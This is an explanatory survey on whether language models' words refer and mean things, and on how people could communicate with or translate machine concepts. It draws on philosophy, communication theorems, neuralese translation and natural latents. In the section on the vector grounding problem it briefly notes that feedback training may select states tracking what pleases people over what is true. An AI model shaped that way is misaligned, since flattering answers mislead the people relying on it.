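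The objection is more convincing for a single word like "and" than for a whole language, since far fewer things fit a structure that large. Piantadosi and Hill also cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples connecting words with the world to match the rest of their structure to the world, though someone still had to supply those examples.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

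The other main reply grants that meaning needs reference but denies that each speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but it was Gödel who proved this. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel, so that belief can't be what connects the name to Peano. The connection comes from the name's history, which runs back through other speakers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would have no such history and would refer to nobody.

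The same goes for ordinary nouns. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet when one of them points at an elm and says "beech", we consider the remark false. Their word refers to beeches because they use it as the experts do. The text a language model learns from has this kind of history too, so the model's words might inherit their reference as Luke's did. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that they do. Whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the others use them.

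Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't intend to keep a word's existing reference, which they say is necessary for borrowing that reference from other speakers. They use Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When that person calls the aardvark "Napoleon", they aren't referring to the emperor. Intentions also determine which meaning of an ambiguous word a speaker is using. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which she has in mind.

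One of their reasons for denying that language models have intentions is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both cases. This reason is weak because it describes only the first step. The later layers of a standard language model change those numbers according to the surrounding words, so the two uses can end up with different representations. Their other main reason is that training only rewards the model for predicting pieces of text, so any intention it has would concern pieces of text. Bonard (2024) gives a good answer to arguments of this kind in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* He argues that working out what a writer intended may be the easiest way to predict what the writer will put next, so training could give the model that goal as a means of predicting text. He claims only that we can't rule this out by looking at what the model was built to do.

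Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain how people learn so much from outputs that mean nothing. They answer that the reader supplies an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words and picking the interpretation most likely to be informative. That may describe what readers do, but the pretence works much too often to be luck, so something in the model must track differences that affect whether its sentences are true.

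In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose two conditions for such tracking to count as reference. An internal state must carry information about a thing through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they don't refer to rain because nothing selected them for carrying it. Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They think training on human feedback can help a language model meet both conditions, because it can reward the model for being right about the world. But if people favour agreeable answers over true ones, training will select states that track what pleases people.

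### Whether a machine can communicate

A machine's words might refer to things without the machine communicating with anyone. Bonard follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that human communication depends on intentions that people display openly. Suppose Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect her. He has changed the detective's mind without telling the detective anything. If he instead looked the detective in the eye and threw the handkerchief down in front of them both, he would be telling the detective something.

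This openness lets people mean more than their words do. When Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Adrien assumes that her answer is relevant and concludes that there is no beer.

Bonard proposes testing machines for this kind of communication in three steps:

1. Use the best available theory to list the mental capacities that human communication requires.
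2. Find or design experiments that reveal whether someone has those capacities.
3. Adapt the experiments and give them to the machine.

In one existing experiment, Sally puts her candy in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a basket. The machine has to say where Sally will look. To answer correctly that she will look in the box, it must distinguish what Sally believes from what is true. If the machine does as well as people on tests like this, that is evidence that it and humans can communicate.

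The method does not require anyone to understand how a neural network works internally, just as we don't need to understand brains to know that people communicate. But a machine can pass a test without having the capacity the test is meant to measure. The language model BERT seemed to match people on a set of language tasks called SuperGLUE, then did very badly when researchers changed the wording, because it had relied on keywords that gave away the answers. A robot could also converse by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Bonard therefore wants finer-grained tests, including some that compare activity inside the network with activity in the brain. He also allows that some conversations may require feelings, as when a grieving person wants a friend to understand what the grief is like.

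Passing these tests would be good evidence that a machine can build common ground with us, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the tests measure human capacities and a machine might mean something in a way that people don't.

### Contents that people do not have

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that AI systems could have "alien" contents, ones that humans lack. They describe much of their discussion as exploratory.

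For many purposes, we need an AI system's outputs to have meanings we share. A doctor wants the output of a diagnostic program to mean that the tumour is malignant. But suppose people in some community are dying younger for unknown reasons. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else. It identifies a crucial factor and points to a few instances: some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. It could also be a cause that cuts across "disease", "violence" and our other categories, so we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

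At least we would know that the system was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't, and we might learn to do the same from enough examples. In Cappelen and Dever's other case, an AI makes maps and is free to improve its own methods. Over time it adopts stranger projections and a non-Euclidean geometry, merges spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and uses symbols that have meaning only in combination. Eventually we might not recognise the results as maps, and then we would not even know what kind of content to look for.

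An AI system's English sentences may not have their usual English meanings. Cappelen and Dever say that if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need an argument before concluding that the output means Lucie is high risk. That argument has to come from metasemantics, the study of what gives signs and states their content. They suggest, for illustration, that the meaning of GPT-3's sentences might depend partly on how the web archive that supplied its training text extracted and stored that text.

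This worry seems less serious for a chatbot than for a credit-scoring program. A chatbot learned "high risk" from people who used the phrase, so on Mandelkern and Linzen's view its use of the phrase could inherit the usual meaning. A scoring program may have learned only from repayment records, and a programmer may have labeled one of its outputs "high risk". The programmer's use of the phrase then has the ordinary history, but that history doesn't ensure that the program sorts people by risk as we understand it.

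Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why radical interpretation might not recover alien content. First, we might have no category that sorts things as the machine does, even if we could see that it was sorting them intelligently. Davidson could accept some cases of this, since he allowed for partial failures of translation. The second reason is more serious. His method needs a speaker with beliefs and desires, or at least rational actions, and a machine may have none of these, which would leave the interpreter unable to apply the principle of charity. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an interpreter may be able to start instead from the human purposes that people build such systems to serve.

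### Bridging to a content we already have

If nothing in our language means the same as the machine's output, we can look for something in our language that corresponds to it, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. In the easiest cases, a similar content is close enough. For example, two people rarely associate exactly the same information with a name, but they can still use it to talk about the same person or thing. In other cases the two contents overlap, as when someone describes a painting accurately but leaves out much of what it shows.

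In harder cases, we need a rule for matching one kind of content with another. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so we can't translate "ouch" into a statement. But we can match it with "I am in pain", which reports the pain. Cappelen and Dever find such a match by asking what role a content plays, for example in explaining what people do or in changing what others believe, and then looking for a content of ours that plays a similar role. To do this for an AI system, they would first have to describe these roles in a way that isn't specific to humans.

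Health officials might try the phrase "exposure to an unknown infection" for the data-mining system's output. That would fit the patients and the birds and could suggest useful precautions. It would not fit the high-pressure system, so the officials and the machine would sort some new cases differently. Bridging can produce much shared success, and it often produces enough shared reference to work with, but it produces a shared concept only if the match is exact. People can also easily forget that the match is approximate once they all use the familiar phrase.

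### Integration and deference

The alternative, which Cappelen and Dever call integration, is to acquire the machine's content by joining in its use. Hewitt and colleagues make a related proposal, to coin new words for machine concepts. Coining a word is easy, but Cappelen and Dever distinguish two things it might achieve.

Suppose a red light on the machine flashes whenever it detects its unfamiliar factor, and people start calling such cases "gloobish". In semantic deference, "gloobish" is defined by reference to the machine, as "has the feature that the machine picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can set up a word like this, just as someone who knows no Greek could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean. The new word wouldn't let them do anything they couldn't already do by quoting the Greek.

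In metasemantic deference, "gloobish" means the feature itself. Deferring to the machine explains how the word got that meaning, but the machine isn't part of the meaning. Most of us use "elm" this way, to mean a kind of tree rather than "whatever botanists call an elm". Integration requires this kind of deference, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure that we can defer to a machine in this way. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more, and a machine may not know anything. The machine's contents may also depend on something other than deference. If they come from causal interaction with other users, people could acquire them by interacting with the system for long enough. If they come from conventions of truthfulness and trust, a machine may be unable to take part in those conventions.

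Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model can borrow people's meanings, because it can't intend to. Here people would be borrowing from the machine, and they plainly can intend to use "gloobish" as it does. But if the machine's outputs mean nothing, people have no meaning to borrow, and only the definition that mentions the red light would work.

Someone who merely defers understands very little. A nurse who calls patients "gloobish" when a machine's light flashes may, through metasemantic deference, succeed in referring to the feature, and she can pass on true information about who has it. But if the light breaks, she can't sort the next patient. She shares reference with the machine but not the concept, and she doesn't know why the feature shortens lives. After seeing thousands of cases, she might learn to sort new ones herself, and would then share at least part of the concept.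 To understand the rationale, she would also need an explanation, such as how the same factor harms both patients and birds.

### Telling content from mere mechanism

If machines can have unfamiliar contents that arise in unfamiliar ways, it becomes hard to say what doesn't have content. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions. Alex replies that these are human requirements, and that rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in certain places.

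To answer Alex, Cappelen and Dever ask why any fact should give a sign its meaning, a question they call meta-metasemantic. The levels are easier to follow with a name:

| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whom does "Aristotle" refer to? | Aristotle |
| Metasemantics | What makes the name refer to him? | A chain of uses that leads back to him |
| Meta-metasemantics | Why does the chain matter, rather than what speakers believe about him? | We use names to pass on information about distant people whom we know imperfectly |

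According to the last answer, contents serve a purpose. Alex's crystals don't serve any such purpose, but an AI's internal states might. In Cappelen and Dever's example, an AI that helps guide the world economy plays simulated games against itself and other systems. Someone proposes that its outputs represent probabilities over strategies for those games. This proposal about content is plausible if it helps us judge when the system is guiding the economy well and when it has gone wrong.

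That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a state has content, but it is less useful for deciding which content the state has. Two interpretations of the economic AI might explain its successes and failures equally well, which is Quine's difficulty again. Applying the standard also requires knowing what the system is for. If a machine and people had no comparable use for contents, Cappelen and Dever would go up another level and ask why such uses matter, and they admit that there may be no level at which this has to stop.

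Hattiangadi and Schoubye attack an earlier and more specific proposal from Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book, that an AI's term can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information associated with that term in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text about the name came from a famous boxer, then on this proposal a bank's chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A theory could avoid this result by letting the rest of the conversation help determine the reference. Their more general objection is harder to answer. Most effects don't represent their causes, so a causal connection alone would not distinguish the chatbot from the rock. Mollo and Millière's requirement of a history of selection is one way to distinguish them.

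### Whether machine abstractions are incommensurable with ours

Cappelen and Dever are hopeful that people can find some way to engage with alien contents, but the philosopher Beatrice Fazi is much less hopeful. In *Beyond Human* (2021), she argues that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, forms abstractions that are no longer constrained by human ways of representing things. She calls these abstractions incommensurable with ours, meaning that the two have no common measure. If she is right, no explanation can re-present the machine's procedure in human terms.

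Fazi takes "incommensurable" from the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn applied it to rival theories. Cappelen and Dever mention a common example, that physicists before Einstein may have had no way to express exactly what "mass" means in relativity. But physics students learn both theories and can say where they differ. Kuhn later distinguished translating a language from learning it, and thought people could learn what they couldn't translate. Incommensurability in his sense would rule out an exact bridge to a machine's concept, but not integration.

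Fazi's conclusion rules out shared concepts altogether only if people cannot learn a machine's abstractions, and a network forming them without human guidance doesn't show that people can't. A network might learn by itself the difference between a living and a dead group of Go stones, which human players also know. Her argument is stronger against the hope of following the computation step by step. Yet people can sometimes know why a solution works without following how the machine reached it, as players do with AlphaGo's invasion of the corner.

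*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises Ellie Pavlick's view that thought experiments alone won't settle whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, so researchers should study the representations themselves. Claims of incommensurability seem to need empirical study too. If people who had seen enough gloobish cases could sort new ones as the machine does, they would have learned the concept, even if nobody could define it in existing words. If they kept failing, the concept might be beyond them, or nobody might yet have found the right examples to teach it.

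## Proofs about communicating without a shared language

Some computer scientists have proved theorems about what two parties can accomplish together when they start with no common language. They set aside whether a machine's outputs mean anything. A theorem applies to any speaker, however strange, that meets its conditions, so its value here depends on whether people and machines meet them.

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, a 2007 draft of work they published in 2008, Juba and Sudan imagine that an extraterrestrial, Alice, contacts a human, Bob, by radio. They ask what Bob wanted from the conversation and whether he got it, rather than whether he translated her messages correctly, because a wrong translation can go unnoticed. For example, Alice might take "left" to mean "right", "clockwise" to mean "counter-clockwise", and so on through every such pair. If nothing reveals the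 swap, the conversation will make perfect sense to both of them.

### Users, servers and goals

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2009) extended this idea from one kind of task to tasks in general. The theory has three parties: a user with a goal, a server that can help achieve it, and the world, which is everything else. In the paper's standard example, the user is a computer that has to print documents, and the server is a printer whose format the computer doesn't know.

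A goal consists of a description of how the world may behave and a rule, called the referee, for deciding whether a course of events counts as success. The tasks go on forever, and the user achieves the goal if it makes only finitely many mistakes. A server is helpful if some user could achieve the goal with it, no matter what has happened before. A cash machine that keeps your card after three wrong codes is not helpful in this sense, because the right code would no longer work.

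Sensing is a test the user can apply to what it has observed so far to check whether it is making progress. The test is safe if it keeps reporting failure whenever the user is failing at the goal. It is viable if it stops reporting failure within a limited time once the user has a working strategy. A useful test needs both properties, because a test that always reported failure would be safe and one that always reported success would be viable, though neither would measure progress.

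Suppose the documents are single bits, and there are two possible printers. One prints the bit it receives and the other prints the opposite. If the computer gets no report on the result, no strategy works with both printers, because whatever it sends, one of them will print the wrong bit. Now suppose someone reports after each page whether it was right. The computer starts by sending each bit unchanged, but its printer is the one that reverses bits.

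| Bit to print | Bit sent | Bit printed | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |

After one spoiled page, the computer changes its strategy and makes no more mistakes.

### The universal user and the cost of its search

Goldreich and colleagues proved that the same approach works much more widely. For any class of servers, there is a single "universal" user that achieves the goal with every server in the class, without knowing which one it has, if a list of strategies meets two conditions. First, for every server in the class, the list must contain a strategy with a sensing test that is viable with that server and safe with all the servers in the class. Second, the user must be able to compute which test belongs to each strategy and how long to wait before relying on that test.

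The universal user works as follows:

1. It takes the next strategy on the list.
2. It follows that strategy for the waiting period and ignores the test, because earlier attempts may have left the server in an odd state.
3. It then keeps the strategy until the test reports failure, and goes back to step 1.

Safety ensures that the user doesn't get stuck with a failing strategy. Viability ensures that the user keeps a good strategy once it reaches one. If the test sometimes gives false alarms, the user has to return to strategies it has already dropped, for example by trying them in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3.

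This search can take an enormous number of attempts. Suppose a printer swaps the letters of the alphabet according to a secret key. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and a user that tried them one at a time could spoil almost that many pages. A person would print the alphabet once and read the key off the page. The person needs only one page because they use everything printed on it, whereas the universal user uses only a verdict of right or wrong.

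Sometimes there is no such shortcut. Goldreich and colleagues consider servers that do nothing until they receive a password. If the referee counts every round without help as a mistake, then for any user, some *k*-bit password leads to at least 2^(*k*−2) mistakes on average. For 20 bits that is 262,144 mistakes, and each further bit doubles the number. They conjecture that the search is much more efficient for some natural classes of servers. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) reports later work that equates building a universal user from sensing with designing an online learning algorithm, which learns from each result as it arrives.

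The order of the list also matters. Quine's linguist could sensibly try "rabbit" first, but with a very different speaker the right strategy may come so late in the list that nobody would ever reach it.

### Why the ability to check matters

In most tasks, a user who can't tell success from failure has no reason to drop a bad strategy or keep a good one. But if wrong codes have no effect on a door's lock, you can get in by trying every code, even if you never notice which one worked. Goldreich and colleagues prove a general version of this for goals where one correct message per session is enough and the other messages have no effect.

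Juba and Sudan's original result shows more precisely how checking limits communication. Bob wants Alice to help him with yes-or-no problems that his ordinary computer can't solve in a reasonable time. He can succeed with any suitably helpful Alice if the problems are among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it might need an enormous amount of time.

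Bob goes through the possible ways of interpreting Alice's messages. Under each interpretation, he cross-examines her with random follow-up questions, chosen so that a false answer would very probably lead her into a contradiction. If her answers don't hold up, he moves on to another interpretation. (A computer program that checks mathematical proofs gives a user a similar way to test an answer without trusting its source.)

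This method fails outside PSPACE. Juba and Sudan consider a class of helpful Alices that includes, for each Alice, every version of her who speaks in another easily computed code. For any problem outside PSPACE, every Bob fails with at least one Alice in the class. Earlier researchers had found the same limit for a Bob who understands Alice perfectly but doesn't trust her. So in this setting, lacking a common language limits Bob exactly as much as lacking trust, because in both cases he can use only answers he can check.

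Measuring progress towards the application's goal is also the main difficulty in engineering work on goal-oriented communication, according to *Goal-oriented Resource Allocation for Collaborative Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026). The paper concerns wireless devices that already have a common protocol and must decide which data to send.

### What a checkable goal leaves open

Goldreich and colleagues equate the meaning of communication with the goals it achieves. They cite Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab!" and whose assistant brings a slab. On this view, if a printer correctly prints the pages a computer sends it, the two need no further shared meaning.

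Another of their examples suggests that this is too generous. They show that Bob can use a server that solves a different problem from his, provided that each problem can be efficiently converted into the other. For instance, Bob may want to know whether certain logical formulas are true, while Alice only answers questions about who can win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. Programs can rewrite either kind of question as the other, so Bob could get correct answers about logic from Alice even though she only answered questions about Hex. The two would succeed together, but his messages and hers would refer to different things.

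A more demanding goal makes the theorem's guarantee stronger. Suppose the nurse whose machine flashes a red light at "gloobish" patients wants to predict the light for each new patient, and she sees afterwards whether she was right. That feedback gives her a perfect sensing test. If any strategy on her list sorts patients as the machine does, she will eventually find it and sort new patients the same way the machine does, which would mean they share a concept.

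If the machine's distinction is alien in the strict sense, no strategy she could learn to apply would sort patients correctly, so the list would not meet the condition and the theorem would not help her. Even if she finds the right strategy, she can't be sure that she has made her last mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether people can learn a machine's concepts, but it shows that feedback on new cases would be enough if they can.

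Shared rationale is harder to establish this way, because the nurse might have reached the same answer for a different reason. Someone would have to check that she had applied the machine's reason.

### Translating a message by the belief it produces

Very different translations can lead to success at the same task. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed a stricter standard than task success for neural networks that learn to communicate with each other. In one of the paper's games, two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, but neither can see the other. The networks driving them exchange lists of 64 numbers, which Andreas and colleagues call "neuralese". The lists might encode a car's exact position, or only the fact that it is entering the intersection.

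Andreas and colleagues count a neuralese message and an English one as translations of each other if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. There are no translated examples to learn from, because nobody speaks both languages. Matching a network's message to what people say in the same situations isn't enough either, because people and networks may choose to mention different things.

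Let *x_a* be what the speaker observes, *x_b* what the listener observes, and *z* the message. The listener's belief after hearing *z* is

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a}p(z\mid x'_a)\,p(x'_a,x_b)}$$

In words, the listener gives more weight to situations in which the speaker would have been likely to send that message. The mismatch between a message *z* and a possible translation *z′* is then

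$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\mid z,z'\right]$$

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The formula averages this divergence over situations where speakers would likely use the two messages. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest *q*.

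Andreas and colleagues use an example with shapes to show how this differs from translating for success at the task. One language has a word for every shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The possible shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. If the speaker says "hexagon", the translation "many" leaves the listener undecided between the hexagon and the octagon, and the divergence is about 0.69. The translation "few" makes the listener think of the triangle, so the divergence is infinite, but the listener is certain to pull the correct lever. A translator optimized only for success at the task would choose "few" and so mislead the listener about the shape.

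Andreas and colleagues choose "many" because they want people to form true beliefs about what a network is communicating. They prove that translating this way lowers the average reward by at most √(2*D*) if rewards range from 0 to 1, the listener acts sensibly on its beliefs, and the mismatch is at most *D*. A mismatch of 0.005 therefore lowers the average reward by at most 0.1. When the mismatch is 0.5 or more, as in the hexagon example, the bound doesn't rule out losing the whole reward.

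They tested the method on the driving game and on two games in which a listener must pick out a colour or a picture of a bird. For the driving game, they recorded pairs of people playing nearly 400 games and exchanging more than 2,000 messages. They built a simple model of a human listener, which agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two tasks. Translation by belief did best in both picking games. The model listener did slightly better with translated colour messages than with human ones, which suggests that the network had found a more effective way of describing colours.

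The driving game was harder. In one test, the listener saw two situations and guessed which one the speaker had been in, so random guessing would be right half the time. The comparison method, "direct" translation, chooses whatever the other side would most probably say in the same situation.

| Speaker and listener | Direct translation | Translation by belief | No translation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
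| Network to network | | | 85% |
| Person to model human | | | 77% |
| Person to network | 45% | 61% | |
| Network to model human | 45% | 57% | |

Translation by belief did better than guessing but fell far short of a common language. In another test, a network drove alongside a replay of a real person's game. The pair completed the task 67% of the time with either method of translation and 64% of the time with random translations. Completing the task was therefore very weak evidence that the network had understood anything.

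When the mismatch is close to zero, this approach establishes shared reference to the speaker's situation. It also comes fairly close to establishing a shared concept within the game, because the messages must produce the same beliefs in many situations. But the average gives little weight to rare situations, where differences between concepts are most likely to appear. The method always returns the best phrase available, even if that phrase is poor. A large mismatch for every phrase would warn that the players had no adequate way to express the network's message.

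### Translating from a body of messages alone

Andreas and colleagues could compare beliefs because people and networks played the same game. Researchers have many recorded messages from sperm whales but share no task with them. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) asks whether a translator could learn from such recordings without any translated examples.

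Their method is to choose the translator whose output is most plausible as English. Suppose a whale's message means "I just got back from the reef. At the reef, there were a lot of sea turtles." A translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin" only in the first sentence produces an incoherent text. The language model GPT-3 assigned such a text a probability about 10,000 times lower than that of the correct one. Using "ocean basin" in both sentences is also implausible, because sea turtles don't live down there. Over enough messages, a wrong translator should produce something implausible.

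Goldwasser and colleagues assume that there is a correct translator, which they picture as a mermaid fluent in both languages, and that it is among the candidates. They also need a source of plausibility judgements that never rules out a correct translation. Their main theory also requires different messages to have different translations. This is awkward because they suggest that the mermaid might translate talk about the whales' sonar as "(something about echolocation)", which would give many messages the same translation. They sketch an extension that allows for this loss of detail.

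They prove bounds for two simplified models of language. In one, each language is a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. Their example uses a few Welsh sentences about fish. The word *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* probably means "shark". The other words then fall into place. With high probability, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most

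$$C\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha^{2}d}+\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{\alpha^{2}m}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of concepts in the target language, *r* the number in the source language, *d* the average number of facts per concept, *m* the number of messages, and α the degree to which the two sets of facts agree. *C* is a fixed constant.

More messages reduce the second term but not the first, because two concepts with the same pattern of connections can be swapped without anyone noticing. If the agreement α falls by half, the language needs four times as many facts per concept to keep the first term the same. A richer structure therefore leaves fewer possible interpretations, which supports Piantadosi and Hill's view of meaning. But the bound also shows that the structure must overlap with facts we already know.

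The other model assumes nothing about the structure of either language except that some share α of possible texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow," is nonsense in both. Producing one of these texts reveals that a translator is wrong. Suppose α is 10% and a translator takes 1,000 bits to describe, roughly enough for a one-to-one dictionary of 170 words. By the paper's formula, being 99% sure of an error rate below 5% requires about 840,000 messages, from a language with at least 13 million possible messages. The paper also proves that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

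Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models only on randomly generated artificial languages, and the errors fell as the theory predicts. The bounds cover how much data a translator needs but not the computing time, which could be prohibitive. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies the same problem for codes that artificial agents develop among themselves.

If the assumptions hold, this approach establishes shared reference for most messages. It can't show that people share a speaker's concepts, because it assumes that a correct translation exists. If a machine's messages expressed a concept people don't share, the method would still produce the most plausible English translation.

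A fluent translation wouldn't reveal the error either. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, much like Bob and the Alice who swaps left and right. Bob could discover the swap by asking Alice to meet him at the first house on the left, but nobody can run that test on a collection of recordings.

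## Theoretical arguments about whether two minds can translate each other's concepts

Some theorists expect minds that face the same world to develop many of the same concepts, so that a machine's messages can usually be translated. Others suspect that a machine could use concepts that people cannot express. Even when people share the machine's concepts, they may be unable to tell whether its reports translate what it knows or only repeat what they would believe anyway.

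### Why different minds might find the same ideas

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that people could converse with extraterrestrials who wanted to cooperate. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he gave two reasons to expect both sides to think in similar ways.

One argument for shared concepts is that every problem-solver must economize because its time, space and materials are limited. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible subsets of features, so a mind that treated each whole scene as unique would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. Grouping features into objects avoids this. Minsky expected aliens to think in terms of objects, causes and goals because he saw no easily evolved alternative.

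Minsky also argued from what he called sparseness, meaning that some useful ideas have no close alternatives that are equally simple. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest Turing machines, which are small sets of rules for reading and writing symbols, and ran the first few thousand. Most of them stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. A machine that counted in a similar but different way would need far more rules, so Minsky concluded that a mind trying out simple processes would find ordinary arithmetic long before any alternative.

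Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and by the time you have repaired everything you have only renamed the numbers. If you instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, so the numbers are no use for counting.

Minsky applied this reasoning to the worry that two people might mean different things by "green" and never notice. He argued that one of the two meanings would probably be much more complicated, so both people would learn the simpler one. This is a fair answer to Kripke's sceptic, since a program for quus is longer than a program for plus. It works less well against Goodman, who pointed out that "green" looks simple to us and "grue" looks simple to someone who grew up with it. Minsky's argument needs a neutral measure of simplicity, and what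 is simple for a brain may not be simple for a neural network.

He called his own arguments "very weak". People are poor judges of which ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy but takes very complex brain machinery. He also accepted that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants, and that beings far more advanced than us might have concerns we could not understand. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect shared concepts of number, and perhaps of object and cause, but little reason to expect that people share whatever concept lay behind AlphaGo's shoulder hit.

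Wolfram (2022), in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, also draws on experiments with simple programs but emphasises how strange the programs are. Programs picked at random often behave in elaborate ways that people can't summarise. One of them, rule 30, repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells based on each cell's colour and its neighbours' colours. It generates random-looking numbers well, though Wolfram says we don't really understand even fairly basic things about it. He thinks translation between almost any two sophisticated processes is possible in principle, but doubts how much people can translate in practice. For example, the human idea of excitement might apply to dogs, but it is unclear what it would mean for the weather.

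A trained network differs from both men's examples because training selects it for success at a task. Whether it shares our concepts should therefore depend partly on which concepts help predict the world.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for features of the world that make a concept translatable. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain their observations using latent variables, or latents, which are quantities an agent infers instead of observing directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

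She can be certain if her latent meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires that once you know the latent, learning about one part of the world gives you no further information about the other. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips, you will expect many heads in the next 1,000. But if you already knew that it lands heads 90% of the time, the first batch would not change your expectations. The second condition, redundancy, requires that you can determine the latent from either part alone. For instance, you can tell the colour of a bicycle from any one of several small patches in a photograph of it.

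In symbols, a latent Λ meets both conditions when

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here *H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*₁. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural". The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. Any moderately large region gives nearly the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by observing those in a distant region.

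Their main theorem is that any latent satisfying redundancy is a function of any latent satisfying mediation. Suppose Alice can read the value of her latent from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ and always gets the same answer. Suppose also that Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once its value is fixed. Alice's two readings are then independent too, but they must still always agree. This is possible only if neither reading can vary once Bob's value is fixed, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

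If Alice's latent is natural, she can recover it from any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob can translate in both directions.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use *X*₁ as his latent, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by seeing *X*₁ again. To guarantee translation in this case, Alice must be able to determine her latent from *X*₁ alone. Bob might instead use *X*₂, so she must also be able to determine it from *X*₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

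### A coin and two batches of flips

In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority side nearly satisfies redundancy, because the two batches will usually have the same majority unless the coin is almost fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

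A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is seriously in doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The uncertainty is roughly one bit in that 6% of the range, so the average over the whole range is about 0.06 bits.

If Λ approximately satisfies mediation and Λ′ approximately satisfies redundancy, the theorem becomes

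$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

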